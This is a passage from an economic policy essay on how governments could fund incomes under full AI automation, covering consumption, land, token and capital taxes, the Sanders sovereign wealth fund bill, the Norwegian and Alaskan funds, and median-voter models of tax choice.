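where own spending is what the person takes out of her own capital income instead of reinvesting it. Someone with no capital gets only the second part. At Hungary's standard value-added tax (VAT) rate of 27%, the highest in the European Union, that would be 21% of average consumption. At 100% it would be half, and at 900% it would be 90%. As the rate rises without limit, everyone's consumption becomes equal, yet the reward for investing stays the same. With no tax on capital income, this is the best possible outcome in the model.

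### Why limits on that tax bring capital taxes back

Nobody could collect a 900% consumption tax for long, because an owner who hid one unit of consumption would save nine units in tax. She could register her house and aircraft as business assets, or have her own robots grow her food and build her furniture, leaving no purchase to tax. Korinek and Lockwood expect evasion, administrative costs and untaxed home production to limit tax rates once taxes no longer discourage work. They note that the harm from such distortions tends to rise with the square of the tax rate. Governments could respond by taxing some goods more than others, such as goods that people use together with untaxed ones, but this would only partly solve the problem.

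If the consumption tax is capped, the best policy under Proposition 4 is to set it at the cap and add a tax on capital income. A small capital tax does almost no harm, because people were already saving the right amount and a tiny change from the best choice makes very little difference. It also moves consumption to people who need it much more. The harm grows as the rate rises, and the best rate is higher when ownership is more unequal and lower when savers respond more strongly.

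A flat consumption tax is also limited, even if nobody evades it, because it changes who consumes but leaves total consumption at what the owners had planned to spend. In the earlier example with *θ* at 1, that is 5% of net output. Using US output in 2025, average consumption would be about $3,800 per resident, and a 100% tax would give someone without capital $1,900 a year. With *θ* at 2, owners spend much more, and the same tax would give that person $19,700, which is above the poverty line of $15,960.

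In the case with *θ* at 1, consumption more than doubles every year, so the payment would reach the poverty line in just under three years. This is ideal in the model because its households would willingly accept very little at first in return for much more later. Real people without wages would need money for rent and food immediately. A government that wanted to pay them more at the start would have to borrow or tax capital, and either would reduce investment. Korinek and Lockwood also propose taxing capital directly, but for a later stage in which AI systems absorb most output for their own purposes and a consumption tax would raise little. The rate would depend on how patient people are.

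Growiec and colleagues add that consumption taxes usually take a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's. If the government pays everyone an equal amount from the revenue, this effect is reversed. They also find that a consumption tax reduces income inequality less than a tax aimed at capital, because it does not tax what owners reinvest.

### Does taxing consumption slow growth?

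Trammell and Patel seem to give two answers on whether a consumption tax slows investment. In a note added a few days after publishing their essay, they write that a flat consumption tax with equal payments would cause no inefficiency in an AK economy. Elsewhere in the essay, they write that using a consumption tax to equalize incomes would slow growth about as much as redistributing capital would. Both can be true because the tax's effect on incentives is separate from its effect on who ends up with the wealth.

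A flat consumption tax doesn't change the incentive to save. But a 100% consumption tax is like a levy on half the capital, and its effect on growth depends on who gets that half. Suppose owners reinvest 80% of their income, so output grows by 88% a year. If the government gives half their capital to people who reinvest 50%, the average reinvestment rate falls to 65% and growth falls to 67% a year, even though saving is as rewarding as before. For this reason, Trammell and Patel argue that continual redistribution in any form slows growth if rich people's wealth tends to grow faster than other people's.

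An ordinary consumption tax does little to slow investment, because owners keep their capital until they spend it. If they pay the tax out of money they had already planned to spend, and recipients spend each payment as it arrives, investment doesn't change. Growth slows if recipients borrow against future payments or run down their own savings because they expect more money later. It also slows if owners keep consuming as much as before and pay the tax by investing less. Constant tax rates and restrictions on borrowing against future payments would help protect growth, although the restrictions might be hard on people who needed money early.

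A flat tax would not stop capital from becoming concentrated among those who save the most. To prevent that, Trammell and Patel want richer people to pay a larger share of their wealth in tax over their lifetimes. A consumption tax could do this with higher rates for bigger spenders, but that would again weaken the incentive to invest. Suppose an owner's rate is 50% this year and her growing consumption will push it to 100% next year. Goods that cost her $1.50 now will then cost $2, so the reward for waiting a year to spend falls from 120% to 65%.

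Expected changes in a flat rate have the same effect. Owners who expect a new government to raise the tax have a reason to spend now, while those who expect a cut have a reason to wait. Trammell and Patel consider this a risk of relying on consumption taxes when a government can't commit to future rates.

### Land and natural resources

A tax on unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and owners can't move land abroad to avoid it. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of total income, which limits how much the tax can raise. Trammell and Patel point out that if a tax took more than the full rent, nobody would want to own the land.

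Five per cent of US net output in 2025 would have been about $3,750 per resident, less than a quarter of the single-person poverty line. But the revenue would grow with the economy, and once output was 4.3 times larger, the same 5% could pay every resident the poverty-line amount. An economy growing by 88% a year would reach that size in about two years and four months. Resource taxes could therefore support a fixed floor soon after full automation, but they could not fund an indexed transfer of 21% of net output unless resources became much scarcer. If they did, growth would be slower and resource owners would collect a larger share of income, so the tax would raise more when other taxes were raising less.

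Urban land pushes the current share above 5%. Its value comes mostly from being close to other people, and a government can tax that value because a whole city can't easily move. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to fade if factories can go anywhere, which would bring the limit back towards 5%.

Even a perfect land tax can displace investment, because landowners would have invested some of the rent and the recipients might consume it. The displacement rule therefore still applies. The tax avoids only the additional harm of making new investment less rewarding.

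In practice, resource taxes would also fall partly on investment. A farm's price includes its irrigation system, so a tax based on that price would tax the irrigation too. Korinek and Lockwood point out that known deposits of rare earths are fixed, but companies can find more if exploration is profitable. Growiec and colleagues consider energy attractive to tax because electricity is easy to measure. Sunny land is limited, but people can build any number of solar panels, so a tax on solar electricity would mostly be a tax on investment.

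### Rents and what counts as a normal profit

A rent is anything an investor earns above the normal return, for example from a monopoly. Korinek and Lockwood argue that if governments could identify rents, they could tax them at very high rates without discouraging investment.

In theory, a cash-flow tax leaves the rate of return on investment unchanged. It lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately but gives no deduction for interest. Suppose the rate is 50% and a company buys a $100 robot. The deduction saves it $50 in tax, so the robot costs it only $50. A year later the robot and its output are worth $220, and the company keeps $110 after tax. It has turned $50 into $110, the same return as without the tax. The government has in effect paid for half the robot and received half the proceeds, so it comes out ahead only on projects that earn more than the normal return.

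This works only if the government also pays its share of losses, which few finance ministries would want to do. Korinek and Lockwood add that a very high profit may not be a rent, because it might be the reward for taking a risk that usually loses money.

Full automation would make rents even harder to recognize. If every robot factory earns 79% a year, that is the normal return, even if it looks enormous by today's standards. A 50% tax on returns above 10% would then work like a 44% tax on all capital income, though it might sound like a moderate windfall tax. With *θ* at 1, it would reduce growth from 111% to 50% a year.

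The timing of deductions would also matter much more. US law lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment in the first year. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to end this. The change would be fairly technical today, but it would become a heavy tax on investment if returns were much higher. If a company must spread a $1 deduction evenly over five years, the deduction is worth 88 cents at a 5% return but only 25 cents at 79%.

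There is still a reasonable case for changing the current rules. Korinek and Lockwood note that companies that borrow can sometimes deduct interest on top of accelerated depreciation, which subsidizes their investment. Ending the interest deduction would remove the subsidy without taxing the normal return.

### Inheritances and unsold shares

Trammell and Patel think inheritance taxes discourage saving less than most other taxes on wealth do. People seem to care less about what their heirs will get than about their own future consumption, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones.

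High returns strengthen this argument. For someone who expects to die in 30 years, a 50% inheritance tax costs as much as a wealth tax of 2.3% a year, which at a return of 79% equals an income tax of about 3%. But the inheritance tax would also raise little revenue, about 2% of net output if a thirtieth of all wealth were inherited each year. It might do more to limit family fortunes than to pay for anyone's income in the early years, and much longer lives or permanent trusts would weaken the tax further.

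Waiting has a similar effect on capital gains taxes. According to ITEP, a US tax policy institute, American law taxes the rise in a share's value only when the owner sells. Suppose the rate is 50% and an owner sells after ten years. At a 5% return, the tax costs her as much as a 44% tax collected every year, but at a 79% return it costs only as much as a 9% yearly tax. The higher capital gains tax that Amodei suggests would therefore do little harm to investment under the current rules. It would also raise little money, since people who reinvest nearly everything rarely need to sell. According to Leddy, ITEP's researchers would tax gains as they build up or when heirs receive them. Taxing gains every year would raise much more money, but it would slow growth like any other capital income tax.

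### Robots, compute and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood argue that the effect of a tax in an automated economy depends more on who buys the taxed product than on what the product is. The obvious products to tax are robots, computing hardware ("compute") and tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. A tax on a family's bill for a cleaning robot's services is a consumption tax. If a steelmaker uses the same type of robot, the tax raises the price of steel and of everything made from it, including new robots.

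In the one-product version of Binder's model, each dollar of sales requires 57 cents' worth of machines and leaves 45 cents after materials and wear. A 3% tax on every sale takes 3 of those 45 cents, or nearly 7% of net output, and lowers maximum growth from 0.79 to 0.74 a year. The tax's share of net output is more than twice its official rate because companies also pay it on the materials they buy from each other.

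VAT avoids taxing investment by letting companies reclaim the tax on their purchases, so that only the final consumer pays. Korinek and Lockwood recommend the same treatment for taxes on tokens and robot services. They would tax ownership of robots and compute mainly in a later stage, when AI systems absorb most output, or earlier if consumption taxes could not raise enough. But tokens used to plan a holiday look much like tokens used to design a factory, so owners could avoid the tax by charging personal use to their companies.

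In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that doesn't follow this principle, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044; U.S. Congress, 2026). Two House committees are due to consider it. The bill would tax AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever led to the larger tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue, which would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, childcare and care for older people.

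Because the tax falls on AI companies' sales, it would apply to services that other businesses use to make things. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would also pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. This part of the tax would fall only on business use, the opposite of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

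Casar might not see this as a flaw. He wrote in The American Prospect that the tax should slow job losses as well as pay for jobs. Common Dreams quotes him as saying the tax would work even before AI companies made a profit. That makes the revenue more dependable, but a company could owe the tax while losing money, so it does not fall only on rents.

At its starting rates, the tax would raise little money and slow growth only slightly. Every $100 billion of AI sales would bring in about $3 billion, roughly a thousandth of what it would cost to give every US household a poverty-line income. If AI services made up a tenth of companies' costs per dollar of sales in the one-product economy, a 3% tax on them would lower maximum growth by less than 1%. Brookings researchers cited by Leddy expect a tax specifically on AI to slow adoption and raise less than its supporters hope. Another House bill,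 from Representative Andrea Salinas, would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity and raise a projected $1.76 billion a year.

Casar's bill ties its tax rates to unemployment, so they could climb as automation spread, but that link might fail when automation was nearly complete. According to PRIA's unofficial summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which includes people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none. It leaves out people who no longer want a job, so the unemployment rate could fall after most of the population had permanently given up on paid work.

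Some arguments for taxing business use of AI are sound while companies still need workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument for a tax on each automated job also applies while there are workers to replace. A profits tax doesn't change how much firms automate in their model, but it could still reduce the total number of machines people build. Once there are no workers to replace, only this effect on total investment remains.

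Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to eventually stop reducing inequality. They argue that AI software will become abundant and earn almost nothing, while the scarce hardware that runs it earns nearly all income. Their conclusion may be too strong for a tax like Casar's, because the price of a token also pays for chips and electricity. But companies could avoid much of such a tax by running models on their own hardware instead of buying AI services.

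Governments could also limit the number of machines directly. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap robot and compute production, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. They treat this as equivalent to a capital tax combined with a basic income. But the two differ in a way that matters for growth, because owners can still invest more under a tax, whereas a cap limits production however much they want to save.

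### What older theory and evidence can tell us

In the 1980s the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd concluded that governments should eventually stop taxing capital income, because the penalty a constant tax places on saving compounds over time. Judd found that even a government that cared only about workers without capital would eventually choose a zero rate, since more capital would raise their wages.

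Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020) that this doesn't generally follow from the original models. In Judd's model, the best long-run tax is well above zero whenever *θ* is greater than 1, partly because owners with a high *θ* save more now to protect their future consumption if they expect heavy taxes later. When *θ* is below 1, the best rate falls to zero, but possibly only after centuries of high taxes.

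The compounding in Chamley and Judd's argument would occur even without labour, and it would be far more severe at a return of 79% than at 5%. But Judd's claim about workers assumes that they earn wages. Without wages, people who own nothing gain from additional machines only if they receive some of the output through a tax, a transfer or a gift. They would have no reason to want a zero tax on capital unless a consumption tax or public ownership could support them instead.

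In 1995, Nancy Stokey and Sergio Rebelo concluded that even a major tax reform would probably change long-run US growth very little. US income taxes rose sharply during the Second World War and stayed high, yet average growth hardly changed. In the models they found most realistic, much of growth came from people acquiring skills, which mainly takes their own time. But Rebelo had shown in 1991 that an income tax permanently lowers growth when an economy can accumulate everything it needs for production, as a fully automated economy could.

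In the textbook economy with scarce workers, raising the capital income tax from 30% to 40% would eventually lower output by perhaps 4% to 7%, depending on how fast capital wears out. Over 30 years, that would reduce growth by at most a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is hard to detect among wars, recessions and new inventions. In an AK economy with a return of 0.788 and *θ* at 1, the same increase would cut growth from 67% to 54% a year.

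This also limits what we can learn about full automation from welfare states. In *Growing Public* (2004), the historian Peter Lindert found no clear sign that countries with large social budgets had grown more slowly. *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth* (2014), by Jonathan Ostry, Andrew Berg and Charalambos Tsangarides of the International Monetary Fund, found that redistribution generally did not harm growth, except possibly in extreme cases.

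These findings are good evidence against the claim that high taxes always ruin an economy. But the countries in both studies grew through new technology and better-educated workers, so lower saving would mainly have affected their level of income rather than its growth rate. Spending on schools, health care and childcare also helped them grow, but it would do little for growth under full automation. The transfers could also be much larger than any in the data, since replacing lost wages would take 72% of net output.

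Lindert's explanation of how large welfare states kept growing may be more useful than the growth figures. These states relied heavily on broad taxes on consumption and labour, and often taxed capital more lightly than countries with smaller social budgets did. An automated economy would lose the labour taxes, but it could still follow these states' example by collecting as much as possible from consumption before taxing investment.

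## Public ownership of capital and rules for paying it out

A government can also give people an income from machines by owning some of the machines on their behalf. A sovereign wealth fund holds shares for the public as a whole, and the state hands out part of the earnings or spends it on public services. Universal basic capital instead gives each person their own stake and the income from it.

Public ownership does not lower the reward for new private investment. Suppose a fund owns half of all existing companies and an investor builds a $100 factory with her own money. At a return of 79% a year, she keeps the whole $79. A 50% capital income tax would leave her $39.50.

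The government still has to acquire the shares. Korinek and Lockwood find that an unexpected one-off levy on existing capital would do less harm than a continuing tax on its normal return. But they consider such a levy impractical, because a government that has imposed one may impose another, and owners would fear expropriation.

A government that buys its shares avoids this problem but needs money. Much of the revenue from a consumption tax would come from what owners would otherwise have spent on themselves, so using it to buy shares could increase total investment. Borrowing would achieve little under full automation, because lenders who could earn 79% elsewhere would demand about the same rate from the government. Buying earlier, while governments can still borrow at a few per cent, might be much cheaper. Korinek and Lockwood describe early stakes as a kind of insurance that would pay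 little if AI stalled and a lot if it transformed the economy.

### How much to pay out

A fund that earns a return *r* and pays out a fraction *p* of its value each year grows at a rate of *r* − *p*. If the return is 5%, a 5% payout uses up all of it and the fund does not grow. If the return is 79%, the same payout uses up only about 6% of it, and the fund grows at 74% a year.

The table shows a fund that owns half the capital in an automated economy with the net output and population of the US in 2025. At g* = 0.788, total capital would be about $95,000 per resident, so the fund would hold about $48,000 for each. Recipients spend everything they receive, and private owners reinvest 80% of their income. Without the fund, the economy would grow by 88% a year.

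| Yearly payout, share of fund | Share of return paid out | First-year payment per resident | Payment after five years | Economy's initial growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | $2,400 | $95,000 | 98% |
| 20% | 25% | $9,500 | $180,000 | 84% |
| 33.5% | 43% | $16,000 | $154,000 | 72% |
| 50% | 63% | $24,000 | $101,000 | 58% |
| 78.8% | 100% | $38,000 | $38,000 | 37% |

With a 5% payout, the economy grows faster than it would without the fund, because the fund reinvests a larger share of its income than private owners do. But the first payment is about 15% of the single-person poverty line, and payments take two years and seven months to reach that line. With a 33.5% payout, payments reach the poverty line immediately, but the economy grows more slowly.

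The fund in the last row has the same effect as a fixed floor, so growth starts at 37% and rises as the fund's share of the economy shrinks.

Paying out less today can also reduce the payment on a given future date. The payment after *T* years is proportional to *p* × *e*^(−*pT*), which is highest when *p* = 1/*T*. Someone who cared only about the payment five years from now would want a 20% payout, and someone who cared only about the payment in ten years would want 10%. People who have just lost their wages will probably want a payout much higher than either.

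### When private owners reinvest more

A fund that reinvests less of its income than private owners do will own a shrinking share of the economy. If the fund in the table paid out half its return, its share of all capital would fall from 50% to 23% after five years and 9% after ten. To keep its share constant, it could pay out only 15.8% of its value a year, the same fraction of their capital that private owners consume.

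Within a single company, this dilution happens when the company sells new shares. Suppose the fund owns 50 of 100 shares, and the company doubles in size by selling 100 more at the market price. If the fund buys none, it owns a quarter of a company worth twice as much. Its stake has the same value as before, but it has a smaller share of the votes and of future profits. The fund's stake isn't diluted when the company expands using its own profits, because the fund's share of those profits is reinvested too.

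Dilution matters more for inequality than for living standards. In the example where the fund pays out half its return, payments after ten years are about 51 times their original size, even though the fund owns only 9% of the capital. A government that cared mainly about poverty could accept the dilution. One that wanted to keep incomes or political influence fairly equal would have to limit payouts or keep acquiring shares.

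### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would create a very large fund almost immediately. It would give the public half the shares in every company with more than $200 million a year in sales from data centres, AI computing hardware, AI models or advanced robots. Companies with other lines of business would have to split them off.

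The companies would have to issue new shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. The company would keep its machines and cash, but its existing shareholders would own only half of it.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates the fund's value at current share prices and says that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each resident. But Congress would decide how to divide that money between direct payments and spending on health care, education or housing.

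This payout would be about 1.4% of US net output in 2025, far too little to threaten explosive growth or for people to live on. Paying everyone the single-person poverty-line income from a fund of this size would require paying out 78% of its value a year, almost exactly the 79% return in Binder's main estimate. But that estimate is of the return on what machines cost to build. Share prices already include a good deal of expected growth, so a fund worth $7 trillion on the stock market might earn a much lower return.

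The office adds that the companies would bear any loss in their value and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would still lose income, because the dividend is 5% of the fund and would shrink with it.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The payout would be 5% of the fund's average market value, but the bill would not require the fund to sell shares to pay it. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders own the other half. Those shareholders could reinvest their part, though not necessarily in the same companies. If the fund sold shares instead, the buyers would pay with savings that could have bought new machines.

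Public control of companies could affect growth more than the payout would. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint company directors, who could put goals such as worker welfare, public safety and environmental sustainability ahead of profit. A 5% payout on half the shares is 2.5% of a company's value, or about 3% of a 79% return. If the public directors lowered that return by a tenth, they would slow growth about three times as much as the payout. Sanders might accept slower growth, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. American Action Forum also worries that directors with the same goals on rival companies' boards would weaken competition. The bill forbids such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

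### What a second levy would do

The bill would also tax every share issue after the initial transfer, although Sanders's office calls the transfer a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

Suppose a company is worth $200 after the first transfer, with 100 shares in the fund and 100 in private hands. It needs $100 for a factory that will be worth exactly what it costs. Investors know that the fund will receive a free share for each one they buy, so they pay only 50 cents a share. The company sells them 200 shares and gives the fund another 200. The company is now worth $300, of which the fund owns $150, the new investors own $100 and the original private owners own $50. The original private owners' stake has fallen from $100 to $50, and they would break even only if the factory were worth $200.

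Reinvested profits would avoid this penalty, because the fund would already own half of each dollar the company put into new machines. Borrowing would also avoid it. The bill would therefore do little to discourage investment by a profitable chipmaker, but it could seriously harm a young company that pays its engineers in shares and needs outside money to grow.

The original 50% tax would also apply to each new AI company once its yearly sales reached $200 million, according to a summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Anyone who founded a robot company after the bill passed would expect to give up half of the company if it succeeded.

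Owners of established companies might also expect Congress to take shares again, this time half of those they had left. If they expected to lose half their shares every *T* years, their average annual return would fall by 0.693/*T*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Expected time between levies | Equivalent capital income tax at a 79% return | Equivalent tax at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|
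| 20 years | 4% | 69% |
| 10 years | 9% | 139% |
| 5 years | 18% | 277% |
| 2 years | 44% | 693% |

At today's returns, even one more levy expected in ten years would wipe out an investor's gain. At a return of 79%, a levy every ten years would do little harm, but frequent levies would be a heavy tax. Someone who invested $100 one month before a levy would have about $53 after it, so owners would have good reason to hold back or to invest in something the levy didn't cover.

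A repeated levy would still slow growth less than the equivalent capital income tax if the fund reinvested nearly all its earnings. The tax revenue would pay for consumption, while the shares the fund collected would continue to finance machines.

The bill may never take effect. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. In August, IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service thought companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

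### Smaller and voluntary stakes

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has made its own proposal, a Public Wealth Fund. According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The Decoder notes that OpenAI does not explain how the fund would be financed. The payout rule is also vague, which matters because the fund would not grow if it paid out all its returns.

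In July, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested that each leading US AI developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the annual payment would be around $100.

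Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic who sees OpenAI's offer as a political move to win the administration's favour. Axios also notes that the government would gain a financial interest in whether OpenAI could release its models. The offer might still be a useful start, since a fund is easier to enlarge than to create. Anthropic has supported a version with individual ownership, in which everyone would have a capital account and people whose jobs are exposed to AI would get priority.

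In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes expanding the UK's Sovereign AI Fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. The fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value. One such asset is a connection to the electricity grid. Byrne says firms like Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033.

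If companies could refuse to trade shares for an earlier grid connection, the trade would discourage investment much less than a compulsory levy. The government could also ask for more shares in a fast-growing economy, where opening early is worth more. At a return of 79%, a factory that opens a year early and reinvests everything will be 2.2 times as large on any later date. Its owners could give up half their shares in exchange for that extra year and still have more than if they had opened a year later and kept them all. At a 5% return, they could give up only about 5%. But a government that earns shares by rationing grid connections has less reason to build enough of them.

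Byrne's main motive is public trust. He cites a poll in which 65% of the British public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. He thinks people will adopt AI faster if they expect to gain from it.

### Why people could not sell their stakes

Growiec and colleagues argue that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer their stakes or accumulate other people's. People with urgent bills would sell their stakes to people who didn't need the money right away.

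A stake the size of Sanders's fund would be worth about $20,500 per person. Suppose it earned 79% a year, and someone with no other income spent $20,000 a year, selling shares whenever the return didn't cover her spending. She would run out of money in about two years. If she left the stake untouched for the first year, it would grow to $45,000, enough to support the same spending permanently and still keep growing, but someone with rent to pay may not be able to wait that long.

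Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them quickly for very little. A ban on selling would prevent this only if it also covered borrowing against future payments, because someone who pledges all her payments to a lender has in effect sold her stake. In 1994 the economist John Roemer designed a scheme in which citizens could exchange special coupons for shares in funds but not for cash.

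The ban would hurt people facing emergencies, and a government would need a way to give new stakes to children. One solution is for each person's stake to lapse at death. Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal for large companies to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend on its domestic sales, so that moving its headquarters abroad would not let it avoid contributing.

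Even with restrictions on individuals, voters can run down the capital together by electing a government that raises the payout. Voters in Norway and Alaska have faced that temptation for decades.

### Norway

Norway has paid its government's oil revenue into a fund since 1996. The fund invests only abroad and is now worth around $2 trillion. Under a rule adopted in 2001, governments may spend, on average over good and bad years, the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% of the fund a year. In 2017, a finance minister from the Progress Party, which had long campaigned to spend more of the oil money, lowered the estimate to 3%.

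Withdrawals exceeded 4% in several of the early years and again around the financial crisis. They have mostly stayed at or below the new 3% limit since it took effect, except during the pandemic. The revised 2025 budget used about 540 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund.

This is good evidence that voters can leave a very large amount of capital invested, even when only a political agreement protects it. But the percentage doesn't show how much spending has grown. Withdrawals rose from about 2% of Norway's non-oil GDP in 2001 to around 13% in 2025 because the fund grew so much. Norwegians could therefore spend more almost every year without breaking the rule, and most of them also had wages.

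If a government copied the rule under full automation, the result would depend heavily on which part it copied. A 3% spending limit would leave about 96% of a 79% return invested. Spending the expected return, which is the principle behind the limit, would leave none of it invested, and the fund would stop growing.

### Alaska

Alaska's fund, which has over $89 billion in assets, pays part of its earnings directly to residents. A 1982 law sets the dividend by adding up the fund's realized profits over five years, taking 21% of the total, and dividing half of that among eligible residents. The total payout is slightly more than half of an average year's profits.

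In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskan voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings, which pay for the dividend, to help balance the state budget. But oil revenue later collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the formula did not guarantee payment and that legislators had to approve the money each year.

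In 2018 legislators capped the total yearly draw at 5.25% of the fund's average value over five years, falling to 5% from the 2022 budget year. They didn't settle how to split it between dividends and public services. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature did not restore it. The dividend has varied since then. Sanders's bill lists $3,284 for 2022, including a payment towards energy costs, and $1,000 for 2025. At $1,000 per person, dividends account for less than a fifth of the draw.

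Alaska's constitution prevents legislators from spending the fund's principal without a public vote, so the disputes have mostly been over who gets the yearly draw, with some pressure to increase its size. In 2021 Dunleavy asked to draw an additional $3 billion as part of a plan for larger dividends, and legislators refused. The record suggests that people will defend a direct payment with determination, but that they can still lose to those who want to fund schools and roads or avoid an income tax. It gives little support to the idea that voters will inevitably spend the capital.

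The two Alaskan rules would also produce very different payouts at high returns. If the fund earned 79% a year and realized all its gains, the 1982 formula would pay out about 41% of its average yearly value, while the 2018 limit would allow only 5%. A government that wrote its payout rule before full automation could easily choose one of these outcomes without realizing it.

### If the state owned everything

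In the limiting case, the state owns all capital, so a tax has no private investors to discourage. The economy then grows at exactly *r* − *p*, and the payout rate determines both the growth rate and people's incomes. With US net output in 2025 and g* = 0.788, the state could pay each resident $50,000 in the first year while keeping growth at 30%. A payment of $15,960 would allow growth of 86%.

Growiec and colleagues call the equal sharing of all capital income "fully automated luxury communism", a phrase from the writer Aaron Bastani. They point out that a 100% capital income tax with equal payments would distribute income the same way while leaving capital privately owned. But they expect the tax to work less well, because private owners would have reason to hide their capital or move it abroad.

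Public ownership would have its own inefficiencies. Officials may keep funding a bad factory because it is in a politically important constituency, whereas private investors can lose their own money on one. But the state would not have to support wealthy owners' consumption. Suppose private owners who reinvest 80% of their income pay a tax that gives everyone the single-person poverty-line income, and cut their consumption and investment by the same proportion. The economy would then grow by 64% a year. A state that owned everything could make the same payments and match that growth even if its capital were about 16% less productive.

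Public managers might not stay within that margin, particularly if one ministry chose every project. Several competing public funds might do better. They would still depend on the legislature's payout rule, and a single vote to raise the payout from 17% to 79% of capital would more than quadruple everyone's income and end growth.

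## What tax rate voters without capital would choose

In a fully automated democracy, people with little capital and no wages would probably hold most of the votes. They could vote to take a large share of what the machines produce, but taking more now would leave fewer machines to tax later.

### The median voter

Economists usually approach this question with the median-voter argument. Suppose people vote on a single tax rate, and each person prefers rates closer to her own favourite. If voters are ranked by favourite rate, the person in the middle decides the outcome, because at least half the voters would side with her against any higher rate and at least half against any lower one.

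*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) used this argument to explain how much governments redistribute. In its model, the government taxes all income at one rate and pays everyone the same amount, so people with below-average incomes get back more than they pay. Because a few very high incomes pull the average above the median, the median voter usually gains from some redistribution. She chooses a rate below 100% because people work less when taxes rise.

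For example, suppose each additional 10 percentage points of tax lowers everyone's earnings by 8% of what they would earn untaxed. A voter who would earn 60% of the average then prefers a tax of about 36%. A voter who earns nothing prefers 62.5%, the rate that raises the most money.

Meltzer and Richard thought governments had grown mainly because poorer people had gained the vote and because average incomes had risen relative to the deciding voter's. Full automation would push the second trend to its limit if the deciding voter had no capital, because she would have no income of her own. She would want the government to raise as much revenue as possible, and existing machines produce just as much when the government taxes their output. If she thought only about the coming year, she would want a tax close to 100%.

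### Adding growth

In the early 1990s several economists applied this argument to models in which investment drives growth. In *Distributive Politics and Economic Growth*, Alesina and Rodrik (1994) let people differ in how much of their income comes from capital. They found that only a government that cared solely about pure capitalists would choose the policy that maximizes growth. The more unequally capital is owned, the higher the tax voters choose and the slower the economy grows. In *Is Inequality Harmful for Growth?*, Persson and Tabellini (1994) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which young people vote on how heavily to tax the savings they will live on in old age.

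Bertola (1993) showed in *Factor Shares and Savings in Endogenous Growth* that a median voter with little capital tends to slow growth when voting on capital's share of income, but to speed it up when voting on investment subsidies. Under full automation, she would have no wages that could rise with growth, so she would have reason to support these subsidies only if her transfers grew with output.

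### What a patient voter would choose

In each of the models, a voter with less capital wants a higher tax. But a voter with none doesn't necessarily want a very high one, because if she lives on a constant share of capital income, the payments she receives grow as fast as the economy does.

Suppose the tax rate is *τ*, the return on capital is *r*, and capital per person starts at *k*₀. Her first payment is *τrk*₀ a year, and it grows at the same rate *g* as capital. Assume that she and the owners of capital both have a discount rate *ρ* and logarithmic utility (*θ* = 1), so that each 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. From the earlier formula for growth under a capital income tax,

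*g* = (1 − *τ*)*r* − *ρ*

Adding up the discounted value of all her future consumption gives

ln(*τrk*₀)/*ρ* + *g*/*ρ*²

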